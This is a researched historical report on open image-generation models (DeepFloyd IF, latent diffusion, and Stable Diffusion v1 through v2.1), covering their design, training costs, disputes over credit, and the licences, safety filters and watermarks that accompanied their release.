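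LAION supplied most of the training data. Stability AI describes LAION-A as a billion pairs from the English part of LAION-5B, chosen for their visual appeal. DeepFloyd removed duplicates and filtered out watermarked and sexual images. The model card's total of 1.2 billion pairs includes a few internal datasets, and the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepFloyd* also records that LAION-A was only part of the data. IF therefore had more training pairs than Imagen, but outsiders could not reproduce its dataset exactly.

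Anyone could download the weights after sharing their contact details and accepting a licence, reproduced in Stability AI's *DeepFloyd LICENSE AGREEMENT*. The licence allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out military use, surveillance and biometric processing. The model card also repeated DALL-E mini's list of forbidden uses, which DeepFloyd had taken from Stable Diffusion's card. The sample code loaded a safety filter and a watermarking program, but both ran on the user's own computer and could be left out.

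These terms gave Stability AI a record of who had asked for the weights. They could deter a company that feared a lawsuit, but would do little to stop an anonymous user willing to break the licence.

Stability AI called the research licence temporary and promised a fully open version. In October 2024, eighteen months after the release, the project page still described the licence as temporary and listed the second upscaler and a research paper as coming "soon".

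IF never came close to Stable Diffusion's popularity. The 900-million-weight version had 6,312 downloads a month in April 2024, according to its model card. On Replicate, a service that runs models on its own servers, andreasjansson's *deepfloyd-if* has been run 2 million times in total. People were making about 2 million images a day with DALL-E 2 in September 2022. IF also had fewer GitHub stars, a rough measure of programmers' interest, than either of Wang's two repositories, although neither contained a finished general-purpose model.

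The licence probably hurt IF, because nobody could legally build a product on it. Running it also took a powerful graphics card. According to the project page, the first two image stages need 16 gigabytes of memory and all three need 24, though a slower method that moves parts of the model in and out of memory needs only 14. Above all, IF came out eight months after Stable Diffusion, whose users had already built many tools around it.

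### Why the weights took eleven months

The text encoder and training data explain little of the delay. Google had released T5 before it announced Imagen, and LAION had published LAION-5B two months before the announcement. DeepFloyd had to filter the data, but it reached an FID similar to Imagen's without Google's internal collections. Wang's code was public almost at once, and other researchers soon had it working on small datasets, though the bugs took time to fix.

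Volunteers lacked the hardware for a full training run. Google had used 256 of its AI chips for Imagen's base model and 128 for the upscalers. DeepFloyd used 160 A100s, a data-centre graphics processor, for a base model with less than half as many weights as Imagen's. Wang hoped that the code would reduce the job to "just finding the necessary compute" and adding a good dataset, and it largely did. A programmer can write the code alone in a few days but usually needs someone else to pay for the machines.

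Stability AI sponsored Wang's work, supplied computing power for LAION's prior and paid to train IF. It also backed Stable Diffusion, which needs less computation because it works on compressed pictures. It released that model in August 2022, three months after Google announced Imagen. The order in which Stability AI funded these projects and gave them computing power may therefore account for part of IF's eleven-month delay. DeepFloyd has not said when it began training, so the delay does not show how long a team that has the hardware needs to copy Imagen.

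## How Stable Diffusion grew out of latent-diffusion research

Stable Diffusion came out eight months before IF partly because its basic design already existed. Robin Rombach and colleagues published the method, latent diffusion, in December 2021, almost four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Most belonged to CompVis, Björn Ommer's research group, which moved from Heidelberg University to Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, but Patrick Esser worked at Runway, a company that makes video-editing software. Rombach, Esser and Ommer had also created VQGAN, the autoencoder that Crowson steered with CLIP and that DALL-E mini used.

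### From VQGAN to latent diffusion

VQGAN was originally part of an image generator in which a transformer predicted VQGAN's codes one after another, much as in DALL-E. The transformer could handle only a small grid of codes, so VQGAN had to compress pictures heavily, which lost detail.

Diffusion models produced better pictures but required a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues write that training the most powerful ones took 150 to 1,000 days on a V100 graphics processor, and that making 50,000 pictures took about five days on a newer A100. They wanted people without that much hardware to be able to use the method, which they called "democratizing" it.

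They argued that most of this computation was wasted. Most of the bits in a digital picture describe details too fine for people to notice, but a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process them at every step. The researchers therefore used an autoencoder to remove these details and a diffusion model to learn what pictures contain and how they are composed.

The diffusion model is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again. It consists mainly of convolutions, which combine each position only with its neighbours, so it can handle a much larger grid than a transformer. The researchers could therefore compress pictures less than they had with VQGAN.

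### Compressing the picture

The developers train the autoencoder first and then leave it unchanged. The compressed picture, a smaller grid of numbers, is called the latent.

Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of eight and stores four numbers at each position. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions:

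$$\frac{512\times512\times3}{64\times64\times4}=\frac{786{,}432}{16{,}384}=48$$

The diffusion model therefore processes 48 times fewer values, but it is not 48 times faster, because a pixel-based U-Net already does much of its computation on shrunken versions of the picture.

An autoencoder trained only to minimise the difference between pixels produces blurry pictures, because averaging the possibilities gives the lowest expected error when fine detail is uncertain. Rombach and colleagues therefore added two other measures of error. One compares features that an existing image network extracts from the original and the rebuilt picture. The other comes from a second network that learns to tell small patches of rebuilt pictures from patches of real ones, while the autoencoder learns to make them harder to tell apart.

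The latent-diffusion researchers had to stop the numbers in the latent from varying too widely. Some of their autoencoders round each position to the nearest entry in a fixed list, as VQGAN does. Others, including the one in Stable Diffusion, keep continuous numbers and apply a mild penalty that pulls them towards a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.

To test the autoencoders, the researchers used them to rebuild ImageNet pictures and calculated the FID between the originals and the copies, where lower is better. DALL-E's tokeniser scored 32.01, and an autoencoder with continuous numbers scored 0.90. Both shrank each side of the picture by a factor of eight, but DALL-E's tokeniser stores a single code at each position, while the other stores four continuous numbers and so can preserve more detail.

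Some detail is still lost. The researchers warn that their method may be unsuitable for tasks that need high precision.

### Removing noise from the latent

The diffusion model learns in the same way as one that works on pixels, except that the program adds the noise $\epsilon$ to the picture's latent, $z_0$. The U-Net $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the caption $c$, which a text encoder $\tau$ has turned into vectors. The loss has the same form as for pixels:

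$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(c))\rVert^2\right]$$

This loss does not use the decoder, so the program never has to turn a latent back into a picture during training, which saves more computation.

If a latent's values are large compared with the noise, the model determines much of the picture's content in the first few steps of generation. The researchers therefore divided the continuous latents by their standard deviation.

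The caption enters the U-Net through cross-attention. At several layers, the network calculates a query for each position in the picture, and a key and a value for each token of the caption:

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(c),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(c)$$

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The matrices $W$ contain learned weights, $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's internal representation of the noisy latent, and $d$ is the length of each query and key. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for each pair of position and token. Softmax turns each position's scores into proportions that add up to one, and the network mixes the values in those proportions.

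Suppose the caption has only two tokens, "red" and "cube", and one position scores 2 for "red" and 0 for "cube". The proportion for "red" is then $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%, and the proportion for "cube" is about 12%. That position takes most of its information from "red", while another may draw mainly on "cube".

To make a picture with Stable Diffusion's default settings, the program works as follows:

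1. The text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors.
2. The program fills a grid of 64 by 64 positions with random noise, four numbers to each.
3. In each of 50 steps, the U-Net estimates the noise, with a guidance scale of 7.5, and the program removes some of it.
4. The decoder turns the result into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels in a single pass.

Stable Diffusion therefore needs only one diffusion model, while Imagen needs three.

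### How much computation it saved

In their first tests, Rombach and colleagues trained models with different amounts of compression on a single A100. After two million steps on ImageNet, the model that shrank each side of the image by a factor of eight had an FID 38 points better than the one that worked directly on pixels. The two models had about the same number of weights, but the pixel model processed 7 pictures per step and the compressed one 64, for totals of about 14 million and 128 million. The result shows how much further training on one processor gets with compression, but it doesn't show that a latent model learns more from each picture.

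Shrinking each side of the image by a factor of between 4 and 16 gave the best balance between training speed and detail. A factor of 32 removed too much detail, and a factor of only two left training slow.

A comparison of the latent diffusion model with ADM, OpenAI's pixel-based diffusion model, includes all the compute used in training. Both models generated 256×256-pixel images from ImageNet category names.

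| Model | Training, in V100-days | Pictures per second on an A100 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 916 | 0.12 | 10.94 |
| Latent diffusion | 271 | 0.7 | 10.56 |
| ADM with guidance | 962 | 0.07 | 4.59 |
| ADM with guidance and an upscaler | 349 | Not given | 3.85 |
| Latent diffusion with guidance | 271 | 0.4 | 3.60 |

Latent diffusion took less than a third as much training as the plain ADM and made pictures about six times as fast. The training saving was much smaller against the version of ADM that, like Imagen, makes a small picture and then enlarges it. Including 29 V100-days to train the autoencoder, latent diffusion took 300 V100-days, compared with 349 for that version of ADM, though developers can reuse one autoencoder for many models. The training figures depend on the researchers' assumption that one of the A100s they used does the work of 2.2 V100s.

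Latent diffusion did not always improve image quality. On pictures of bedrooms, it used about a quarter of ADM's training computation but had a worse FID, 2.95 against 1.9. Its speed advantage was more consistent. In an inpainting test, latent models trained and generated images at least 2.7 times as fast as a pixel model of the same size, with a better FID.

### The first text-to-image models

The December 2021 paper included a text-to-image model with 645 million weights. The researchers trained it on LAION-400M and then on Conceptual Captions, which Kakao Brain used for minDALL-E. Its FID on Conceptual Captions was 17.01, better than the 22.61 of ImageBART, an earlier model with 2.8 billion weights, and the 28.86 of a VQGAN-based model with 1.5 billion. It was also faster than both. Rombach and colleagues called these results preliminary and expected a larger text encoder and better captions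 to improve them.

The latent-diffusion researchers then trained a model with 1.45 billion parameters, which they described in a revised version of their paper on 13 April 2022. They trained it on LAION-400M for 390,000 steps of 680 images each. This comes to about 265 million images, less than one full pass through the dataset.

The latent diffusion model's FID on COCO was 12.63, close to the 12.24 of GLIDE, a model OpenAI had withheld that has more than three times as many weights. The revised paper reports a test with human raters, but only for inpainting and upscaling, so FID is the only evidence that the latent diffusion model matched GLIDE at generating images from captions.

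In April 2022 anyone could download this model's weights, a 5.7-gigabyte file, or try it in a web demo on Hugging Face. The code repository has an MIT licence, which permits commercial use. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April. The CompVis researchers are very unlikely to have begun this model in response, since they would have had one week to train it, test it on 30,000 captions and rewrite the paper.

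The model was much less convenient than Stable Diffusion would be. The researchers had trained it on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and they warned that users who requested larger images would have less control over the result.

### Stable Diffusion v1

Stable Diffusion v1 is a larger training run of the same method with a different text encoder. The researchers had trained the April model's text encoder from scratch along with the U-Net, and the encoder's dimensions imply over half a billion weights. For Stable Diffusion, they replaced it with the text half of OpenAI's CLIP, which has 123 million weights, and kept those weights frozen. Rombach (2022), in *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card*, credits the Imagen paper with suggesting a fixed, pretrained encoder. The U-Net has 860 million weights, so Stable Diffusion is smaller than the April model even counting its text encoder.

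According to CompVis' code page for *Stable Diffusion*, the model runs on a graphics card with at least 10 gigabytes of memory, which some gaming cards had in 2022. Users with less memory could store the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32.

CompVis trained four versions on parts of LAION-5B.

| Version | Continued from | Training pictures | Size in pixels | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, first stage | Nothing | LAION's pairs with English captions | 256 × 256 | 237,000 |
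| 1.1, second stage | First stage | 170 million pictures that were originally at least 1,024 × 1,024 | 512 × 512 | 194,000 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | English-captioned pictures with high scores for beauty | 512 × 512 | 515,000 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | As for 1.2, with 10% of captions left out | 512 × 512 | 195,000 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | As for 1.2, with 10% of captions left out | 512 × 512 | 225,000 |

The developers left out some captions while training versions 1.3 and 1.4 to improve classifier-free guidance. Version 1.4 is a second attempt at this training stage and does not build on version 1.3.

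LAION used a program to estimate how beautiful people would find each picture. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the program was based on CLIP and drew on ratings from early testers of Stable Diffusion. CompVis kept pictures that scored above 5, were originally at least 512 pixels on each side, and probably had no watermark.

Each training step used 2,048 pictures, so the 1,171,000 steps that led to version 1.4 used about 2.4 billion pictures, counting repeats. That is nine times as many as the April model was trained on.

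CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* lists many weaknesses. The model could not write legible text, often drew faces badly, and struggled with prompts such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. It worked best with English prompts and tended to treat white, Western culture as the default. The developers had not removed duplicate pictures from the training data, as OpenAI had for DALL-E 2, and they noticed that the model had memorised some of them.

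The model card compares versions of Stable Diffusion with one another at different guidance scales, but not with DALL-E 2 or Imagen, so the developers published no evidence that the model was as good as either.

### What it cost

The model card puts the training at 150,000 hours on A100s. The developers used 256 of them, so training would have taken

$$\frac{150{,}000}{256}\approx 586\ \text{hours}$$

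or just over 24 days. This fits Stability AI's statement at launch that the model had trained on its cluster "over the last month".

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, put the market price of training Stable Diffusion at $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. That is $4 per processor-hour. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, also cites Mostaque but gives the original price as about $300,000, or $2 per processor-hour if the hours are the same. The lower figure may reflect a discount or a different way of counting.

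The 150,000 hours probably leave out version 1.4. Rombach's first model card covers only versions 1.1 to 1.3 and already gives that number, and CompVis did not change the number after adding version 1.4. Another 225,000 steps at the average rate would add about 30,000 hours, or $60,000 to $120,000.

Neither price seems to include salaries or failed experiments, and OpenAI had already paid to train CLIP. But many companies could afford even the higher price. Mostaque guessed that DALL-E 2 had taken about one million A100 hours, nearly seven times as many as Stable Diffusion, though he had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's costs.

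The price of training then fell quickly. Clark reports that Mosaic, a start-up specialising in efficient training, worked out a few months later how to train a similar model for $160,000, and by May 2023 had trained one from scratch for under $50,000. Some of the saving came from the design of latent diffusion. Databricks explains that only the U-Net changes during diffusion training, so Mosaic's engineers computed the latents and text vectors once and stored them instead of recalculating them each time an image came up in training.

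### Who did what

Rombach, at LMU Munich, and Esser, at Runway, led the work on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI named them as leaders when it launched the model, and the model card lists them as its developers. They also chose the name, and Mostaque said in a November 2022 interview (Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*) that its likeness to the company's name was their idea.

Stability AI supplied the computing power, which CompVis called a "generous compute donation", and LAION supplied the training data. Stability AI also thanked EleutherAI for support but did not say what EleutherAI had contributed. The clearest link between the two is Crowson, who had worked with EleutherAI and was Stability AI's lead generative AI developer by the time of the launch. Crowson roughly doubled the speed of guidance in CompVis's code and added a sampler, a method of removing noise in fewer steps. Stable Diffusion's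 own program also uses this sampler.

The participants later disagreed over credit. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), which summarises a Forbes investigation, reports that the original developers accused Mostaque of misleading the public about the model's origins. Ommer said that as far as he knew, Stability AI had not heard of the work when his group created it, and that "they jumped on this wagon only later on". Mostaque replied that the company had repeatedly said publicly that it was collaborating with LMU and Runway.

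Both accounts can be true. Ommer's is plausible for the latent-diffusion research of 2021, while Stable Diffusion was trained on Stability AI's machines. The launch announcement supports Mostaque's account, since it credits Esser, Rombach and their earlier paper. According to Forbes, however, some of the company's press releases did not mention how the program began.

### Was it a copy of DALL-E 2?

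In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew call Stable Diffusion a "copycat" of DALL-E 2. They argue that OpenAI made it easier for others to raise money for a similar model and build it, by proving that such a model was possible and publishing many details of its approach. They do not accuse anyone of stealing code or weights. They say that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 was a principal source of inspiration, and that the two models appeared less than five months apart. They think open generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and that a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to prepare.

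Stable Diffusion's design is very unlikely to have come from DALL-E 2, because the latent-diffusion paper was public almost four months before DALL-E 2. The two models also work differently. DALL-E 2 generates a small image from a predicted CLIP vector and then enlarges it. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP only to encode the prompt, and it has an autoencoder that DALL-E 2 lacks.

But the withholding companies did contribute to Stable Diffusion in other ways.

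| Part of Stable Diffusion v1 | Origin | How the developers got it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion on compressed pictures | CompVis and Runway | Their own research |
| Autoencoder | CompVis and Runway | Their own research, building on VQGAN |
| Diffusion code | OpenAI's ADM and a program by Phil Wang | OpenAI and Wang had released it |
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenAI had released the weights |
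| Keeping the text encoder frozen | Google's Imagen | Google had published a paper |
| Training data | LAION | LAION had published it, after filtering it with CLIP |

Rombach and colleagues say in the notes to their code that it "builds heavily" on OpenAI's ADM code, and they thank OpenAI and Wang for releasing their work. CLIP mattered even more, because LAION used it to match pictures with captions and pick out attractive pictures, and Stable Diffusion uses it to encode prompts. All this came from work that OpenAI had chosen to release, so we can learn little from it about whether withholding DALL-E 2 could have worked.

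Imagen is a better example of the effect that Casper and colleagues describe. Google withheld the model but published the paper in May 2022, and within about three months Stable Diffusion's developers adopted one of its main ideas. They could probably have built Stable Diffusion without it, since their April model used their own text encoder, but the result might have followed prompts less well.

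DALL-E 2's technical influence is harder to find. Stability AI's announcement says that Stable Diffusion builds on latent diffusion and combines it with insights from Crowson's models, DALL-E 2, Imagen and "many others". It does not say which insights came from DALL-E 2, and listing DALL-E 2 among several sources is a weaker claim than calling it a principal source of inspiration.

DALL-E 2 showed the public how good generated images could be, and the surge of interest in DALL-E mini soon afterwards showed that millions of people wanted to make their own. This demand probably encouraged Stability AI to spend heavily on training that summer. The final training run came after both DALL-E 2 and Imagen, which is consistent with this explanation.

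Stability AI was already paying for open image generation before then. Mostaque told Weights & Biases in November 2022 that the company had started in earnest about a year earlier, and had begun by supporting groups such as EleutherAI and LAION. He has an interest in presenting the company as a pioneer, and Forbes accused him of exaggerating on other matters, but LAION-5B independently supports this claim. Stability AI helped to fund the dataset, and LAION released it about a week before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2.

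The original DALL-E, announced in January 2021, seems to have done more to encourage this work than DALL-E 2, which followed fifteen months later. LAION built its first dataset to replace the data behind the original model, and Rombach and colleagues compared their autoencoder with DALL-E's, using the same test procedure as DALL-E.

"Copycat" is a misleading description of how Stable Diffusion works. DALL-E 2 may well have sped up its release, but by how much is unknown. Without DALL-E 2, CompVis would still have had its method, a working model and a public dataset of billions of images, and would mainly have needed a sponsor with a few hundred A100 GPUs.

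Casper and colleagues conclude that the best place to slow the spread of risky systems is at the companies that originate them, because originating a system takes far more resources and talent than copying it. But one of the originators here was a university group that wanted its method to be widely available, so OpenAI could not have stopped the work by keeping DALL-E 2 secret. OpenAI might have caused a longer delay by withholding CLIP in 2021. LAION later trained CLIP models of similar quality, but it had used OpenAI's CLIP to filter their training data.

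## The release of Stable Diffusion and its safeguards

Stability AI, which had paid for Stable Diffusion's training, released the model in two stages. Researchers could apply for the weights from 10 August 2022, and anyone could download them from 22 August, according to TokenizedHQ's *Are you looking for a timeline of all Stable Diffusion release dates?*. Someone leaked the weights between those dates.

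### Researcher access, the leak and the public release

ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reports that just over a thousand researchers received the model in the first stage. Stability AI also had more than 10,000 beta testers, who were making 1.7 million pictures a day, or about 170 each, while DALL-E 2's early users could make only 50.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August, based on a single TechCrunch article. The weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where users devoted several threads to generated pictures of naked celebrities. Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, called the leak "unfortunate", according to Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022), which quotes the TechCrunch article. The leak brought general access forward by only about five days,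 since the company was already about to release the weights.

The public version, 1.4, needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Consumer cards had between 6 and 12 gigabytes, according to Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI*, so the model fitted on many gaming computers, though it needed slightly more memory than the smallest of these cards had. It could also run on Apple laptops with an M1 chip, but The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* warned that a picture would take minutes instead of seconds.

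The Stable Diffusion download was small, at about 4.2 gigabytes. The U-Net and text encoder together have 983 million weights, which take up 3.9 gigabytes at four bytes each. The autoencoder accounts for most of the rest.

Anyone with a suitable graphics card could now make as many pictures as they liked, without paying for each picture and without a company seeing their prompts. People without such a card could use DreamStudio, Stability AI's hosted service.

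### Reasons for openness, and objections

Stability AI's leaders mostly justified openness by what people would do with the model. Mostaque said it would "enable billions to be more creative, happy and communicative" and spoke of "democratizing image generation". Christoph Schuhmann of LAION summed up his group's aim as "100% open. 100% free." Stella Biderman of EleutherAI wanted scientists to have access to the technology.

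Stability AI argued more fully in November, in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, that many talented people could do remarkable things with such a model but cannot afford to train one. The first week after the original release supports this. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, describes a program for running the model at home, a Photoshop plug-in under development, and a user who turned a crude drawing of a domed city into a detailed painting with the same composition. OpenAI could have offered such tools through hosted access, but outsiders would have had to wait for it to build or allow them.

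Stability AI's release announcement in August 2022 told users that they were responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and said, "We hope everyone will use this in an ethical, moral, and legal manner". The company's later statement, *Stable Safety*, says more about misuse and adds that researchers and authorities can examine how open models work.

Before the public release, TechCrunch warned that even imperfect fake pictures of public figures could cause serious trouble, and that malicious users could train the model further on their own material. On 28 August, Taipei Times (2022) gave the example of someone with a large collection of photographs of Donald Trump, who could retrain the model to make much more accurate fakes of him. This underestimated the danger, because DreamBooth, a technique that appeared in September, can teach a model a person's face from three to five pictures.

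TechCrunch also expected the law to be of limited help, because few statutes dealt specifically with pornographic deepfakes and new websites could replace any that the courts closed. Willison objected that even if nobody misused the model, it threatened the livelihoods of artists and photographers whose work had been used to train it without their consent. He admitted that he was still excited by the model.

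### What each safeguard could do

Stability AI required researchers to apply for access, which let it reject applicants and record whom it approved, but it could not stop any of the approximately one thousand people with the file from sharing it. The file leaked about a week after they first got access. After the public release, Hugging Face still showed a licence notice before the download, and the change log on Hugging Face (2022) shows that staff reworded it on 24 August to sound "more serious". The notice makes people aware of the rules but does not check what they intend to do.

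The licence, Hugging Face's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. It forbids certain uses, including, according to Willison's summary, breaking the law, generating false information, discriminating against individuals and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, and anyone who offers it as a service must show the licence to users, so the restrictions are meant to apply to every copy.

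Like the terms for DeepFloyd IF, these terms could deter a business but do little to stop a private person making pictures at home. Kamachee and colleagues call such terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models. In the version 1.1 model card on Hugging Face, the developers also warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was unfit for products "without additional safety mechanisms". The licence still let businesses build products on the model and left it to them to add those mechanisms.

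The main technical safeguard was the safety filter, which checked each finished picture. It replaced any picture it classified as explicit with a black image (Boykis, 2022). The filter was on by default, but it ran on the user's own computer, and users could switch it off. Kamachee and colleagues add that some carefully worded prompts got past it even when it was on.

Stability AI's announcement presented the filter as a way to remove pictures "that may not be desired by the model user", not as a way to control users, who could adjust it. The filter could spare someone an unwanted explicit picture, and a website running the model could keep it on for all its visitors. But it could not stop someone who wanted such pictures, and it was not meant to catch a fake news photograph of a clothed politician.

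The developers' sample program also added an invisible watermark. According to the code page, copied on Hugging Face, its purpose was to help viewers recognise pictures as machine-generated. A watermark cannot prevent a harmful picture, but it can help expose a fake if someone checks for it. The sample program added the watermark in a separate step after completing the picture, so a program that left out this step produced unmarked pictures.

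A year later, *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposed training the latent decoder to embed a hidden signature in every picture it produces, so that users could not avoid the mark by skipping the watermarking step. The method came too late for Stable Diffusion v1, because anyone could keep using the original decoder.

Stability AI said that it had learned a lot from its beta testers and used data from the tests to prepare the release, but it did not publish what it found. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the company had tested how easily people could make non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people made or shared without their consent. The testers made 1.7 million pictures a day, which probably provided plenty of evidence about ordinary use but may have provided little about deliberate abuse, because testers have to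 be asked to attempt it.

OpenAI had used some of the same kinds of safeguard for DALL-E 2, but kept control of them.

| Stage | Stable Diffusion v1 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adult material left in | Filtered for sexual and violent pictures |
| Testing | Over 10,000 beta testers, no published tests for intimate imagery | Early users and 23 external experts who looked for faults |
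| Access | By application for 12 days, then open to all | Waiting list for almost six months, then open sign-up |
| Rules | Licence | Usage rules, with suspension for breaking them |
| Prompts | Unchecked on a user's own computer | Checked on OpenAI's servers |
| Finished pictures | Filter that users could switch off | Filter on OpenAI's servers |
| Later changes | Reach only people who choose to update | Reach every user at once |

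Stability AI could have filtered the training data and still released the weights openly. This would have been the hardest of these safeguards to undo, since users would have had to retrain the model instead of changing a setting. The company did filter the training data for version 2.0.

### The dispute over version 1.5

In October 2022, Runway, where Esser worked, uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face. Stability AI asked for its removal. Hugging Face's julien-c wrote in *Legal issue(s)* that Stability AI considered the upload a leak of its intellectual property. He said Hugging Face did not know what agreements the two companies had, and asked both to explain themselves publicly.

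Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach. He wrote that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion, that version 1.5 continued their published research, and that Runway thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers soon withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the case.

Stability AI gave no reason in the discussion for wanting the model removed or for changing its mind. Several users thought the company had delayed version 1.5 because it was worried about sexual deepfakes, and some blamed pressure from a member of the US Congress. Others thought the company had misunderstood its legal position.

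One user argued that the licence had already settled the matter. It grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to share the model and anything derived from it, and version 1.5 was a further-trained copy of version 1.2. The argument is strong for anyone who had downloaded the published model and trained it further. It is less clear that the licence determines which of two partners may first publish a version they made together, and no court ruled on the question. The licence's copyright line names Rombach, Esser and "contributors", but not Stability AI.

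Whatever the legal position, Stability AI could not hold back a version on its own if a partner also had the weights. The arrangement also made it hard to say afterwards who was responsible for a release. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the 1.x releases to Stability AI, but the company told IEEE Spectrum in 2024 that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. In a 2025 trade mark case brought by Getty Images, the English High Court held Stability AI responsible for versions it had offered on its own platforms but not for the release on CompVis' code page, according to PPC Land.

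### Version 2.0 and the filtered data

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, after removing sexual material from the training data with a LAION classifier that estimates how likely each picture is to be unsafe. The model card for version 2.1, reproduced by Azure AI, gives the threshold as 0.1, so the developers discarded even a picture with an estimated 15% chance of being unsafe. A threshold this strict removes more of the explicit material, but it also removes many innocent pictures.

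The company trained the new model from scratch, according to William Fry, a law firm that summarised the Getty judgment. Starting from version 1's weights would have made the filter less effective, because those weights already contained what that model had learned from sexual pictures. The Decoder reports that Mostaque, like OpenAI before him, thought it much easier to add something to a trained model than to remove it.

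Mostaque gave child protection as the reason for the filter: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model". (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual material.) A generator can combine things it learned separately, which is how OpenAI's original DALL-E drew avocado-shaped armchairs. A model that has learned to draw both children and sex may therefore combine them, even if no training picture shows both. Mostaque's reasoning is sound, but it applied equally to version 1, which his company had released three months earlier and people could still download.

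Users also found that version 2.0 was worse at drawing celebrities and at imitating named artists, such as the game illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Many assumed that Stability AI had removed these from the data as well, but Mostaque denied it. The company had replaced OpenAI's CLIP with a text encoder that LAION had trained, and Mostaque said that OpenAI's data had contained "loads of celebrities and artists" while LAION's did not. If he was right, version 2.0 became less useful for faking pictures of famous people largely by accident. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reports the same explanation but suspects, without direct evidence, that fear of lawsuits also played a part.

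Users accused Stability AI of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. During the version 1.5 dispute, some users had argued that a model needs to see naked bodies to draw clothed ones properly, as art students do. Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false alarms, and that version 2.1 drew anatomy and hands better. This only partly supports the users' argument, because the improvement may have come from ordinary pictures of people that the first filter had wrongly discarded, rather than from nudity.

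Mostaque also reminded critics that they could train the model on sexual pictures themselves. This could undo the effect of the data filter, but it took extra work, and few people seem to have done it. Kamachee and colleagues later found far fewer sexual variants of the 2.x models than of the 1.x models on Civitai, a site where people share models. They note that other differences between the versions may also have contributed.

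They also suspect that Stability AI resumed training on sexual material with its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023. Their evidence is indirect. Sexual use rose sharply again, and the company did not state in SDXL's technical report whether it had filtered such material. Stability AI says it applies "robust filters" to the training data of versions it developed alone.

### Why a later safeguard cannot recall an earlier version

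A copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on someone's computer runs without contacting Stability AI, Runway or Hugging Face. None of them can change it, switch it off or find out who has it. By contrast, OpenAI could tighten DALL-E 2's filters for all users at once, and it later shut the model down.

A safer open model therefore replaces an older one only for people who choose to switch, and those who want the removed ability have the least reason to switch. During the argument over version 1.5, one user predicted that restrictions would only lead fewer people to upgrade and split the community between versions. Many users did stay with version 1.5. In August 2024, nearly two years after its release, it was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The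 number of users was probably much smaller, since programs often download the same model repeatedly.

Websites can still make an old version harder to find. In December 2023, when David Thiel reported the abuse images in LAION-5B, he told Fortune that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that were often used to make abusive images and had no safeguards against it. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face eight months later, at the end of August 2024, and called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The IEEE Spectrum article suggests another explanation: its writers had just been asking the companies why the model was still available.

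Civitai continued to offer version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. A spokesperson told the magazine that the site would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

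## How long each withheld capability took to become open

The public could download Stable Diffusion 138 days after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and 91 days after Google announced Imagen. Stable Diffusion had its own design, so these figures don't measure how long it took to copy either withheld model. They also don't show that Stable Diffusion was as good.

### The dates and the lags

| Withheld model | Announced | First open code | First working open weights | First open weights of comparable quality |
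|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 5 January 2021 | Same day | May 2021 at the earliest (CogView) | Between May 2021 and April 2022 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | Same month, from OpenAI itself | Already available | April 2022 (latent diffusion), on FID alone |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | Within a day | Already available | Between August and December 2022 |
| Imagen | 23 May 2022 | Same day | Already available | Probably between April and July 2023 |

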